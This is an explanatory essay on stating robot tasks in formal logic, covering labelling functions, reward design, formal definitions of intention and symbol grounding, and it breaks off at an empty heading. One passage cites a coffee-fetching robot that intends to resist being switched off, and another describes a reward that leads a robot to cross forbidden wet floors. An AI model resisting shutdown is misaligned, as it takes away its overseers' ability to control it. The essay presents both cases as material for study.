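# Specifying an artificial agent's tasks and intentions in formal languages with grounded symbols

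## What it takes to state a task formally

A formal task specification is a statement, in a language with exact rules of grammar and meaning, that settles which behaviour of an artificial agent counts as doing a task. Engineers write such specifications for robots and for programs that learn by trial and error. The usual reason is that English instructions can be ambiguous and may lack a precise meaning, whereas a formula has one meaning. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işik and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for its set of test environments for robots that follow logical formulas. But a formula has one meaning only once its symbols do, and something has to connect those symbols to what a machine senses and does. A symbol is grounded if it has such a connection without needing an outside interpreter.

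### The cup and the wet floor

A person could follow the instruction "Fetch me the cup, and never enter a wet area" as it stands, but a programmer specifying it for a household robot first has to decide which cup is meant, whether "fetch" ends at the desk or in the user's hand, whether a gripper held over a puddle has "entered" it, and whether a damp mat is wet. The programmer also has to decide whether "never" applies only to this errand or for as long as the robot is in use.

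The first step in turning the instruction into a condition is to define states. A *state* assigns a value to every variable of the system. For the robot, these variables include the positions of its base, its gripper and the cup, the water on each patch of floor, and the charge in the battery. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, add the *partial state*, which gives values to only some variables, since people rarely know or care about all of them. "The cup is on the desk" describes a partial state, and a huge number of full states fit it.

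An *atomic proposition* is a basic yes-or-no statement about a state. Two are enough here: *cup*, for "the cup is on the user's desk", and *wet*, for "some part of the robot is in a wet area". A *formula* joins atomic propositions with "not", "and" and "or", and its truth in a state follows from the truth of its parts. So "*cup* and not *wet*" is true in a state exactly when *cup* is true there and *wet* is false. The instruction, however, concerns a whole run of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, and the condition has to do the same:

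> At some step $k$, *cup* is true in $s_k$; and at every step $i$, *wet* is false in $s_i$.

Temporal logic, a family of languages with operators such as "eventually" and "always", shortens this to a few characters. The choice of operator matters. Many of the formulas that Guo and colleagues test have the form "avoid this until you reach that", and "until" constrains only the steps before the robot reaches the target. Under "not *wet* until *cup*", the robot may deliver the cup and then drive back to its charger through a puddle. It may even be standing in the puddle when it delivers the cup, and only the user knows whether that is acceptable.

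This example raises three questions: whether the language can express what the user means, what connects "cup" and "wet" to a camera's pixels, and whether a physical machine with finite memory and imperfect sensors can store the statement and check it.

### From states to labels

The standard way to connect symbols to the world is a *labelling function*, $L: S \to 2^{AP}$, where $AP$ is the set of all atomic propositions and $2^{AP}$ is the set of its subsets. The function maps each state in the set $S$ to the set of atomic propositions that are true in it. With two propositions, *cup* and *wet*, there are four possible labels: neither, *cup* alone, *wet* alone, or both. The function turns a run of states into a run of labels, and a program can then test the formula using only the labels. The run "neither, neither, *wet*, neither, *cup*" fails the instruction at its third step, even though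 *cup* becomes true at the fifth.

Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the labelling function as a set of event detectors. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) also uses the function in reverse, collecting all the states whose label contains a wanted event as the target for a low-level controller. If a knight in a game has to press a blue button, the target is the set of all states in which the knight stands on the blue pressure plate.

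Someone still has to build the detector that $L$ stands for. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) compare an agent without one to an employee whose boss orders her to get the "dax" and throw away the "blick". They also observe that nearly all learning methods of this type use labelling functions that a person designed by hand from the simulator. The benchmark of Guo and colleagues works this way. Its navigating robots can receive camera images, but the environment decides whether a robot is in the green zone by comparing the robot's position with the zone's. Scores on it therefore measure how well an agent plans and moves when the value of *wet* is correct by construction, and are weak evidence about whether the agent could have recognised water. *Do It for HER* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating the labelling function as a black box, and even *Robust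 Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), whose subject is noise, begins from a labelling function that it defines as "perfect". The question of how a symbol could get its meaning has been called the symbol grounding problem since 1990.

The definitions also differ in what the labelling function takes as input. Most take a state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning* takes a state, an action and the next state, so that a proposition can describe an event such as a spill. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) takes the agent's observations. With observations as input, *wet* describes the robot's images rather than the floor, so a robot with a smeared lens can cross a puddle while *wet* stays false. *A Novel Task-Driven Diffusion-Based Policy with Affordance Learning for Generalizable Manipulation* (2025) uses a labelling function on states and a separate observation function from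 states to what the robot receives. I think most engineers would agree that this describes the cup task more accurately, but the robot still acts on images while its success depends on a floor it sees only in part.

### Rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, and "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and the discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for a policy, a way of choosing actions, with the highest expected discounted total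 reward. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments, treats the states, actions and transitions as the environment and the reward as part of the task. The same flat can then be used for different tasks, such as fetching cups or closing windows, by changing the reward.

A reward function is thus also a formal task specification, but it is awkward for the cup task because the user forbade crossing wet floor, and a penalty can be outweighed by a faster delivery. Suppose the designer gives 1 for the cup's arrival, subtracts 0.4 for each step on wet floor, and sets $\gamma = 0.9$. A dry route of twelve steps is worth $0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$. A shortcut of four steps, the second of them wet, is worth $0.9^4 - 0.4 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.33$, so the robot takes the shortcut. Any penalty above about 0.46 would reverse the choice in this flat, but that threshold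 depends on the length of the detour.

Alternatively, the designer could give no reward for arriving if the robot has been in a wet area. The reward then depends on the past, but with the wheels dry again, the state at the desk may not show where the robot has been. Li and colleagues describe the standard fix, which is to add a small memory to the state. The cup task needs only one bit, recording whether the robot has been in a wet area. The robot can keep that bit correct only if it can evaluate the labelling function.

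### Lists, rules and physical limits

A machine needs a rule to hold a specification, because a list of every acceptable case quickly becomes too long to store. A picture of ten by ten black-or-white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible values, about $10^{30}$, and no robot will store a list of the ones that show a wet floor.

Logicians describe this difference by separating a statement's *extension*, the set of things it is true of, from its *intension*, the condition that those things meet. In *Intensional Artificial Intelligence*, Bennett and Maruyama (2021) give the example of chess, which could be defined extensionally by listing every possible game or intensionally by stating the rules. Given the starting position, the rules are enough to reconstruct the list. Bennett and Maruyama grant that the list has one advantage, since looking up an answer takes very little computation, while applying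 a rule takes some work each time.

Bennett and Maruyama (2021) apply the distinction to conduct in a companion paper, *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. A designer could give an agent either the set of all pairs of a situation and an acceptable response, or a sentence that is true of a pair exactly when the response is acceptable. An agent with the set can only copy from it, while an agent with the sentence can judge pairs it has never been shown. They concede that nobody could write out either the set or the sentence for ethics, and propose that the agent infer the sentence from examples.

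Examples can mislead, because different rules may fit the same cases. Suppose that in the robot's first month the bathroom floor was always wet and every other floor was dry. "Never enter a wet area" and "never enter the bathroom" then allow the same runs, so the designer cannot tell from a month of correct behaviour which rule the robot follows. If the dishwasher later leaks onto the kitchen floor, only the first rule keeps the robot out of the kitchen.

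Even a short rule must be one that a machine can check. Thórisson and colleagues point out that a physical goal state must last at least long enough for a detector to register it. A cup that touches the desk for a millisecond and rolls off has not arrived in any useful sense. They add that the resolution of sensors and actuators limits how exactly anyone can achieve a goal state, so they write goals with error bounds. They also hold that every realistic task needs a deadline and an energy budget. A robot can detect the step at which it breaks a "never" rule, but no finite period of dry driving can confirm that it has kept the rule unless the rule has a deadline.

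In *Intensional Artificial Intelligence*, Bennett and Maruyama treat all variables as discrete because no machine has unlimited memory, or sensors and actuators of infinite precision. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) builds these limits into the language itself, which contains only statements that some state of the world can make true.

### Task, goal and intention

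Bennett's paper also sketches chess as a task. The situation is a position on the board, a decision is a sequence of moves from there, and the decision is correct if it ends in victory for one particular player. The rules of chess alone do not determine which decisions are correct, since a parent who means to lose to a child plays by the same rules but has a different task.

A *task* defines what counts as success. Thórisson and colleagues start from a problem, which consists of an initial state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid. The problem becomes a task when somebody assigns it to an agent. A *goal* in the ordinary sense is what the agent pursues, but technical papers often use the word for the target states as well, which can hide a mismatch between the task and what the agent pursues. The robot with the 0.4 penalty has the task of fetching the cup without entering a wet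 area, but it pursues quick delivery and will cross some wet areas to achieve it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and acting intentionally. It credits the philosopher Michael Bratman, among others, with stressing that intending something involves commitment, which is more than wanting it most. In this sense, a robot that has both delivery and recharging among its goals intends to deliver once it has settled on doing so.

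*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) ties the intention behind an act to the agent's reasons for it. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If the robot crosses a puddle while taking the cup to the desk, it intends the delivery, because staying on the charger would be just as good if the cup were sure to reach the desk anyway. The robot fails the task by getting its wheels wet, but it does not intend to wet them, because even if they were sure to get wet anyway, staying on the charger would leave the cup undelivered.

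The definition also covers outcomes that nobody wrote into the task. In Ward and colleagues' example, a coffee-fetching robot has to acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. If its plan requires those steps, it intends all of them, including the resistance. Bennett and Maruyama instead say that an agent has intent if it has an explicit goal and can evaluate any response against it, which they call a fairly narrow use of the word. As evidence of intent, Ward and colleagues can use behaviour, provided the agent adapts optimally to changes in its environment, whereas Bennett and Maruyama need a goal stated inside the agent.

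### Where a correct formula can still fail

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users want, so a specification that a program can check is attractive. But the check compares behaviour with a formula as a particular machine evaluates it, so a robot's log may show complete success even when the robot has done the wrong thing. This can happen if the designer wrote "until" but meant "never", and the robot satisfies the formula but soaks the carpet on its way home. It can also happen if the formula is right but the detector has learned to equate wetness with shine, so the robot avoids polished tiles and drives across a sodden rug. Even with a good formula and a good detector, a camera that takes one picture a second can miss a narrow puddle.

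Formal languages help somewhat here because they keep the formula separate from the detector. An engineer can correct the operator without retraining the detector, or replace the detector without changing the formula. To find out which one is at fault, however, she needs the true value of *wet* from a source other than the robot. A simulator provides it automatically, but in a real kitchen she needs another sensor or a person to check the floor.

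## Formal definitions of intention, 1986 to 2024

An engineer repairing a robot that soaks rugs needs to know whether the robot intended to wet them or only accepted wet rugs as a side effect of delivering quickly. Philosophers have long debated this distinction in people, and since the late 1980s computer scientists have tried to define it precisely enough for machines. In their standard example, a dental patient who is certain that a filling will hurt intends the filling but not the pain. A definition of intention should give that result and be possible to apply to an actual program.

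### Goals that persist

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, analyse intention as a goal plus conditions on when the agent may drop it. They use modal logic, which adds operators for attitudes such as belief to ordinary logic. A *possible world* is one complete way things could go, and in their theory it is a single line of events without beginning or end. At each moment, some worlds fit everything the agent believes. She believes $p$, written $\text{BEL}(p)$, if $p$ is true in all of these worlds. She has chosen some of these worlds, and she has the goal $p$, written $\text{GOAL}(p)$, if $p$ is true in every chosen world.

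The patient chooses only among worlds she believes possible, so she cannot have a goal that she believes impossible. But the same condition makes the pain a goal. She believes that fillings always hurt, so every world she considers possible that contains the filling also contains the pain. All her chosen worlds contain the filling, so they all contain the pain, and $\text{GOAL}(\text{pain})$ is true. *Pro-attitudes*, a page in an online survey of agent theories, calls this the side effect problem and compares it to logical omniscience, the equally unwelcome result that an agent believes everything that follows from her beliefs.

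Cohen and Levesque avoid the problem by requiring an intention to last. *Cohen and Levesque*, the survey's page on their theory (1994), gives the definition in two steps. An agent has a *persistent goal* that $p$ if she has the goal that $p$ will become true, believes that $p$ is not true yet, and will not drop the goal before she believes either that $p$ has come true or that it never will. She intends to do an action if she has a persistent goal of reaching a state in which she believed she was about to do it and then did it. Requiring her to believe she was about to act excludes accidents. A visitor who means to ring the bell but trips and falls against it has rung it without carrying out her intention.

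Suppose the dentist then offers an injection, and the patient comes to believe the filling will be painless. She keeps the goal of having the tooth filled but drops the "goal" of pain, although she has felt none and may still feel some another day. The pain was therefore never a persistent goal, so she did not intend it.

This works because her belief can change. If nobody could persuade a patient that fillings might be painless, she would keep the goal of pain for as long as she kept the goal of the filling. The condition on chosen worlds also means that anything the agent thinks is inevitable counts as one of its goals, so a robot that is sure the sun will rise has the sunrise as a goal.

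Persistent goals can make an agent stubborn. A robot with a persistent goal of delivering a cup can drop that goal only if it believes that it has delivered the cup or never will, so it must keep trying even if the user has found another cup. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a weaker commitment that the agent may drop under a stated condition, such as the user no longer wanting the cup.

To apply the definition, an observer has to know which worlds the agent considers possible, which of them she has chosen, and how both sets change when she learns something. When the agent is the patient, the observer can ask her. *Intentionality*, a set of lecture slides on the theory, also lists "assumptions" that have no counterpart in the structure of worlds, so even a complete description of the worlds would omit some of the theory's conditions, which would have to be added separately.

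### Intention as an attitude of its own

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treated intention as a basic attitude instead of defining it in terms of belief and goals. Their logic gives belief, desire and intention (BDI) each its own set of worlds. They followed Bratman, who argued that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires.

Each of their worlds is a tree with one past and many possible futures, and the branches are the options open to the agent. This separates what the agent has yet to find out from what it has yet to decide, which Cohen and Levesque's single lines of events do not do. If the cup robot does not know whether the bathroom door is open, it considers two trees possible, one with the door open and one with it shut. The branches within each tree are its possible routes. A formula is *optional* if it is true on at least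 one branch from the present moment and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them.

Rao and Georgeff require that each tree the agent believes possible have a cut-down version, with some branches removed, among its goal trees, and that each goal tree have one among its intention trees. An agent with a goal must therefore believe that some sequence of actions could achieve it. But some goal trees may correspond to nothing the agent believes possible, which solves the dentist problem. If one of the patient's goal trees contains a filling without pain, pain is not true in all her goal trees, so it is not one of her goals, even if she believes for the rest of her life that every filling hurts.

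Rao and Georgeff prove that their logic *permits* a patient who has the goal of getting a filling, believes that it always brings pain, and lacks the goal of pain. It also permits a patient who has the same beliefs and does have the goal of pain. Which patient the model describes depends on whether the modeller included a tree without pain among those that represent the patient's goals. The logic can therefore represent the distinction between intended effects and side effects, but it offers no way to find out which of the two the pain is for a given agent.

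The logic says more about when an agent should give up. Rao and Georgeff define three strategies, which are easiest to see if the cup has just smashed on the kitchen tiles. A *blindly committed* robot intends to deliver the cup until it believes it has done so. A *single-minded* one also gives up when it no longer believes that delivery is possible, and an *open-minded* one gives up when delivery is no longer among its goals. With $\Diamond$ for "eventually" and $\mathsf{U}$ for "until", and with $\varphi$ short for "inevitably, $\Diamond p$", the single-minded strategy is

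$$\text{INTEND}(\varphi) \rightarrow \text{inevitable}\,\big[\,\text{INTEND}(\varphi)\ \mathsf{U}\ (\text{BEL}(p) \lor \neg\,\text{BEL}(\text{optional}\ \Diamond p))\,\big].$$

A further axiom forbids the agent to hold any intention forever. Together with blind commitment, it implies that the robot whose cup was smashed will eventually *believe* that it has delivered the cup. To prove that an agent actually achieves what it intends, Rao and Georgeff add the assumption that its beliefs are true, and they concede that real agents often cannot meet this assumption. For example, a robot that mistakes a saucer for the cup can follow all the rules of commitment and still deliver the saucer.

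### Looking for possible worlds in a running program

Programmers were building BDI systems throughout this period, but mostly didn't base them on these logics. Rao and Georgeff (1995) admit in *BDI Agents* that theory and implementation had developed with "little or no connection between them". According to Rao (1996), the main reason was that theorem proving or model checking in such expressive logics takes too much computation. Working systems therefore stored beliefs, desires and intentions as ordinary data structures.

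In a 2000 paper, whose abstract appears on Sciweavers, Michael Wooldridge calls a theory of agency *computationally grounded* if it has an interpretation in terms of some concrete computational model. He objects in principle that most logics of intention lack one. Even with the robot's code and a copy of its memory, nobody can work out which worlds are accessible from its present state, because those worlds are part of the logician's model and correspond to nothing in the program. It is therefore unclear what would make the sentence "the robot intends to deliver the cup" true or false.

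For belief, at least, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling had given an answer in 1986. They described *situated automata*, machines whose states carry information because of how the machine is connected to its surroundings. A machine in state $v$ carries the information that $p$ if $p$ is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in state $v$. The possible worlds are the situations that the machine and its environment can actually get into, and two of them count as alternatives for the machine if its internal state is the same in both.

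Suppose the cup robot has a bit that its moisture sensor sets to 1. The bit carries the information "the wheels are wet" if the wheels are wet in every situation that can occur with the bit at 1. The robot doesn't need a sentence about water in its memory, and nobody has to interpret the bit, because the wiring and the physics determine its content. If a polished tile can also set the bit, the bit carries only the information that the wheels are wet or on a polished tile.

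This has two drawbacks as a theory of belief. The designer has to know every situation that can occur, or she will overestimate the information the bit carries. The machine also can never hold a false belief. If a polished tile sets the bit, the theory implies that the robot knows less than its designer hoped, not that it falsely believes its wheels are wet. A theory of intention has to allow for false beliefs, because people and robots often act on them. The goals remained the designer's. Kaelbling later used a compiler to turn written goals into circuits that pursued them, so the finished machine did not have to contain the goal in a form that an observer could read.

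Wooldridge himself had tried something similar in his 1992 doctoral thesis. According to the survey's page *Wooldridge*, the thesis based temporal logics of belief on the histories that a multi-agent system produces when it runs. Rao's 1996 solution started from the program instead. He gave exact rules for how the programming language AgentSpeak(L) executes, with an intention represented as a stack of partly executed plans. An observer with access to the agent's memory can read its intentions directly.

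That answers Wooldridge's objection for programs written in AgentSpeak(L), but it leaves the words on the stack ungrounded. An entry is named `deliver(cup)` because a programmer typed that name. Many BDI systems also treat a goal only as an event that triggers a plan, so the program has no record of what the plan is meant to achieve and cannot check whether the plan succeeded. The approach does not apply to neural networks, which have no stack of plans to inspect.

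### Guaranteeing the outcome

Under the causal definitions, intention depends instead on whether the agent would still have had reason to act if the outcome had been sure to happen anyway. By this test, the cup robot intended its delivery but not its wet wheels. Applying the test requires a measure of how much the agent values each outcome and a way to express what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) point out in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that Cohen and Levesque's framework has neither.

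Both come from a *causal model*, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that fixes its value from the values of others. To model an outside guarantee, one deletes a variable's equation and sets the variable by hand. The agent has probabilities over such models, because she may be unsure how the world works, and a utility for every way things could turn out. Let $EU(a)$ be the expected utility of the action $a$ she took, and let $EU(a';\, O \leftarrow o_a)$ be the expected utility of an alternative $a'$ when the outcome variables $O$ are set to the values they would have had under $a$. She intends to affect the variables in $O$ if

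$$EU(a) \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU(a';\, O \leftarrow o_a)$$

and no smaller part of $O$ is enough to make this true. $REF(a)$ is a *reference set* of alternatives with which to compare the action.

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis can either stay at home or plant a bomb at the table where Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies, gains nothing from Sibella's death, and loses 200 if he goes to jail. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not say how likely jail is. If the chance is 10 per cent and the bomb is certain to kill both, planting it is worth $100 - 0.1 \times 200 = 80$. In a second version, Louis wants both of them dead and gains 50 from each death, so planting the bomb is again worth 80.

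| Deaths guaranteed without the bomb | Staying at home, if only Rufus's death pays | Staying at home, if each death pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

In the first version, if Rufus's death were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 100, more than the 80 from planting the bomb, so Louis intends that death. If only Sibella's death were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 0 and he would still plant the bomb, so her death is a side effect. Guaranteeing both deaths would also make staying at home the better choice, but guaranteeing Rufus's is enough. In the second version, Louis would stay at home only if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intends both. Without the rule about the smallest sufficient set, Sibella's death would count as intended in the first version too.

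This definition easily handles the dentist example, in which the patient intends the filling but not the pain. She would still want the filling if she were certain to be in pain anyway, but she would stay at home if her tooth were certain to be filled anyway. The definition doesn't require a change in her beliefs or a world where fillings are painless.

A second step identifies the result that an agent intends for each variable it intends to affect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define this as the value the agent likes best among those it considers possible. For example, a surgeon who operates on a lung tumour intends to affect whether the patient lives. The patient may die, but the surgeon considers a cure possible and likes that result best, so the surgeon intends a cure.

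The choice of reference set strongly affects which outcomes count as intended. They describe someone who takes a job that pays \$1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when a second job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, his girlfriend's admiration 3 and his parents' pleasure 2, and working lowers the total by 1, so the job he takes is worth 7. Compared with not working, he intends both the money and the admiration, because not working would be worth less than 7 if he were guaranteed only one of them, but 8 if he were guaranteed both. Compared with the other job, he intends only the admiration, because he would have had the money either way. Including every alternative in the reference set does not solve this. In another of their examples, it implies that a philanthropist who pays for five schools and four clinics, and values them equally, intends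 only the schools. They suggest using whatever counts as doing nothing, or as the expected thing to do, and accept that people may disagree about which that is.

The choice of variables matters just as much. In one version of the trolley problem, a trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, whoever diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death, because the hit is what stops the trolley. If the model has only a variable for his death, the same person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that intention depends on the model, and they think the cruder model fits an agent who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. The model is therefore supposed to reflect how the agent divides up events,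 which an observer of a robot usually does not know.

### Reading intention from behaviour

Ward and colleagues keep the idea of the guarantee but correct the step from variables to results. In their example, an app recommends videos and receives a reward of 1 if the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the app a high reward, but nothing the app shows can cause this. Because falling asleep is the best outcome, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second step implies that the app intends it. Ward and colleagues instead apply the guarantee only in particular circumstances, such as "the user is awake and likes comedy", and look for the smallest set of circumstances that removes the agent's reason to act. This set excludes nights on which the user would have fallen asleep anyway. They prove that, under their definition, an agent intends an outcome only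 if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

They also prove a condition that is quick to check. In a diagram of the model with arrows from causes to effects, an agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through the outcome to something it values. For the cup robot, a path leads from its choice of route through wet wheels to the penalty of 0.4, so the diagram alone cannot rule out that it intends to get wet, and a calculation is needed. If there were no penalty, and no other path from wet wheels to anything the robot values, it could not intend to get wet, whatever the numbers.

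The definition so far still depends on the agent's beliefs and utilities. A case by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows why beliefs matter. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when, in his agitation, he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend his driving to kill him, because he did not know his uncle was in the road.

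An observer can seldom tell what a machine learning system believes in this sense, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition. The observer guarantees an outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended the outcome, subject to the same conditions about smallest sets. They prove that this definition agrees with the one based on beliefs and utilities if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only when it gains from the change. Many simple devices also adapt in this way. A thermostat, for example, stops heating if something else is sure to keep the room warm, so by the behavioural test it intends a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and hold that it is more appropriate the better a system can be described as a rational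 agent.

They apply it first to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent collects a coin while avoiding enemies. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places changed course. By the test, the second agent intended to get the coin and the first did not. However, checking every smallest set was infeasible, so the result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

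Their other subject was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help. They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped if the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued if the user mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it steered the conversation first to monkeys and then to bananas.

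These were demonstrations with single exchanges, and Ward and colleagues treated any change in the meaning of an answer as a change of policy. In one case the test gave a wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that either GPT-4 had not recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee an outcome, but it also gave the model new information. The aspirin case has the same weakness, since a user with an ambulance on the way is in a different medical situation, and advice that depended only on that situation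 could also change.

Physical robots raise this problem too. One example is the robot whose detector has learned to equate wetness with shine. An observer wants to know whether it makes detours to keep its wheels dry. If she covers the puddle with a matt board, which guarantees dry wheels, the robot drives straight across, so it seems to have intended to stay dry. If she uses clear plastic instead, the wheels are just as sure to stay dry, but the robot still makes the detour and the test gives the opposite answer. She can explain this only if her model has a variable for shine, and Ward and colleagues assume that the observer and the agent already share a model. Bennett and Maruyama instead start from the variables of the machine's own sensors and memory, and they identify an agent's intent with the weakest rule that settles its task.

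## How symbols could get their meaning from sensing, 1990 to 2026

A programmer can replace the word `cup` with `zork` throughout an AgentSpeak(L) program, and the robot that runs it will behave exactly as before. The program matches symbols by their shape and does not use what an English speaker knows about cups. Since 1990, philosophers, psychologists and roboticists have argued about what sort of connection to the world would give such a symbol a meaning of its own, and whether a robot could make that connection without a person's help.

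### Meanings that depend on a reader

A *physical symbol system* is a machine that stores symbols as physical patterns and processes them. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conjectured that this is all a machine needs to act with human-like general intelligence (van Hateren, 2015, *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents*).

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) drew on Newell and others for a stricter definition of a symbol system, with eight conditions. The symbols are arbitrary physical tokens, some simple and some composed of others. Explicit rules, which are themselves strings of tokens, combine and recombine the symbols purely by shape. The whole system, rules included, must be interpretable as being about something. A thermostat that turns on the furnace whenever the temperature falls below 70 degrees does not qualify, because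 it behaves in accordance with that rule but contains no token for it.

The last condition requires only that someone *can* interpret the symbols. To show that this need not make them meaningful to the machine, Harnad imagines a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads to more Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world. But a person with no first language could never begin, and Harnad thinks a purely symbolic program is in the same position. The dictionary makes sense to a Chinese reader, just as `deliver(cup)` makes sense to an engineer, but Harnad calls such meanings "parasitic" because they come from the reader's head.

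Harnad also cites the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules about the shapes of the characters. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, but he understands none of them.

Defenders of symbolic AI usually reply that symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad does not deny this, but he thinks finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. For the cup robot, the rule "never enter a wet area" takes one line to write, but most of the work is telling which areas are wet.

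### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad's own proposal builds symbols up from the senses, starting with two human abilities. People can *discriminate*, which means judging whether two things look the same and how much they differ, and they can *identify* a thing by naming it. A person can often discriminate without identifying, for example when telling apart two birds whose species they can't name.

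Harnad proposes that discrimination relies on *iconic representations*, internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses. A system can judge how alike two horses look by laying one pattern over the other and registering the mismatch. But it cannot identify either as a horse this way, because there are too many possible horse patterns and they blend into those of mules and donkeys.

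Identification therefore needs *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from things the system might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could find these features by receiving icons with feedback about their names and adjusting its connections until it named them correctly.

At this stage, a system that produces "horse" whenever it sees a horse is only sorting its inputs. It cannot yet state that *this is a horse*, because it has no way of combining names into propositions. Harnad's last step is to combine them. If the system has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in its senses, it can define

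$$\text{zebra} = \text{horse} \;\&\; \text{stripes}$$

and "zebra" inherits its grounding from the two simpler names. Someone who had seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could then recognise one at first sight. Harnad thinks that a learner could build up the rest of a language in the same way.

Formulas depend on their atomic propositions in a similar way. But a scene with a horse behind a striped fence also contains both a horse and stripes, so a learner would have to ground the relation "has" as well as the names "horse" and "stripes".

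Harnad's account also explains how a robot could learn to avoid polished tiles and drive over sodden rugs. The network keeps whatever features distinguish the categories in the examples it has received so far, and Harnad accepts that this selection is provisional. If every shiny floor in the training images was wet and every dull floor was dry, shine would be an adequate categorical representation of wetness. The robot's symbol *wet* would then be connected to sensing, but it would pick out shiny floors instead of the wet floors the user meant.

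Harnad proposes testing whether a finished system meets the eight conditions and whether it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. If it passes both tests, he considers its meanings intrinsic. He adds that passing would not guarantee that the system has subjective meaning, but he thinks no test could come closer.

### Concepts that reuse perception

In Harnad's scheme, sensory representations support a separate layer of names. Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, questions whether human thought needs that layer. He asks why the mind couldn't simply think with memories of how dogs look and sound, if those memories connect the symbol for "dog" to dogs.

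In Barsalou's theory of concepts, a person who attends to a cat's purr stores a memory of only that component of the scene, which Barsalou calls a *perceptual symbol*. Memories of many purrs form a *simulator*, which can partly reactivate the brain's hearing areas to simulate new purrs. Older theories of thinking in images had lost favour partly because critics assumed that they treated the mind as a recording device. His theory avoids this objection because people store components, which they can recombine, instead of whole scenes.

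He accepts that any theory of concepts has to explain how people form propositions and think about abstract things. In his theory, a person forms a proposition by applying a simulator to something she perceives, such as her "cup" simulator to the object on the table. Abstract concepts come from simulations that combine physical events with inner ones, such as feeling hungry or comparing two things.

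Barsalou contrasts perceptual symbols with *amodal* ones, whose form has nothing to do with what they stand for. For example, the words "blue" and "green" are no more alike than "blue" and "red", although the colours blue and green look more alike. He argues against amodal symbols in the brain by citing evidence that damage to the visual system disrupts people's thinking about categories they know mainly by sight, such as birds. This suggests that thinking about birds uses visual areas, but it does not rule out amodal symbols.

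The evidence also concerns brains, and engineers can build machines differently. Many neural networks are amodal in Barsalou's sense, because their internal codes depend on random starting values. If an engineer trained the same wetness detector twice from different starting values, the same puddle could produce unrelated internal patterns in the two detectors, and both might still work. Bennett and Maruyama nevertheless used perceptual symbols as a basis for defining a machine's tasks in 2021.

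### Keeping track of one cup

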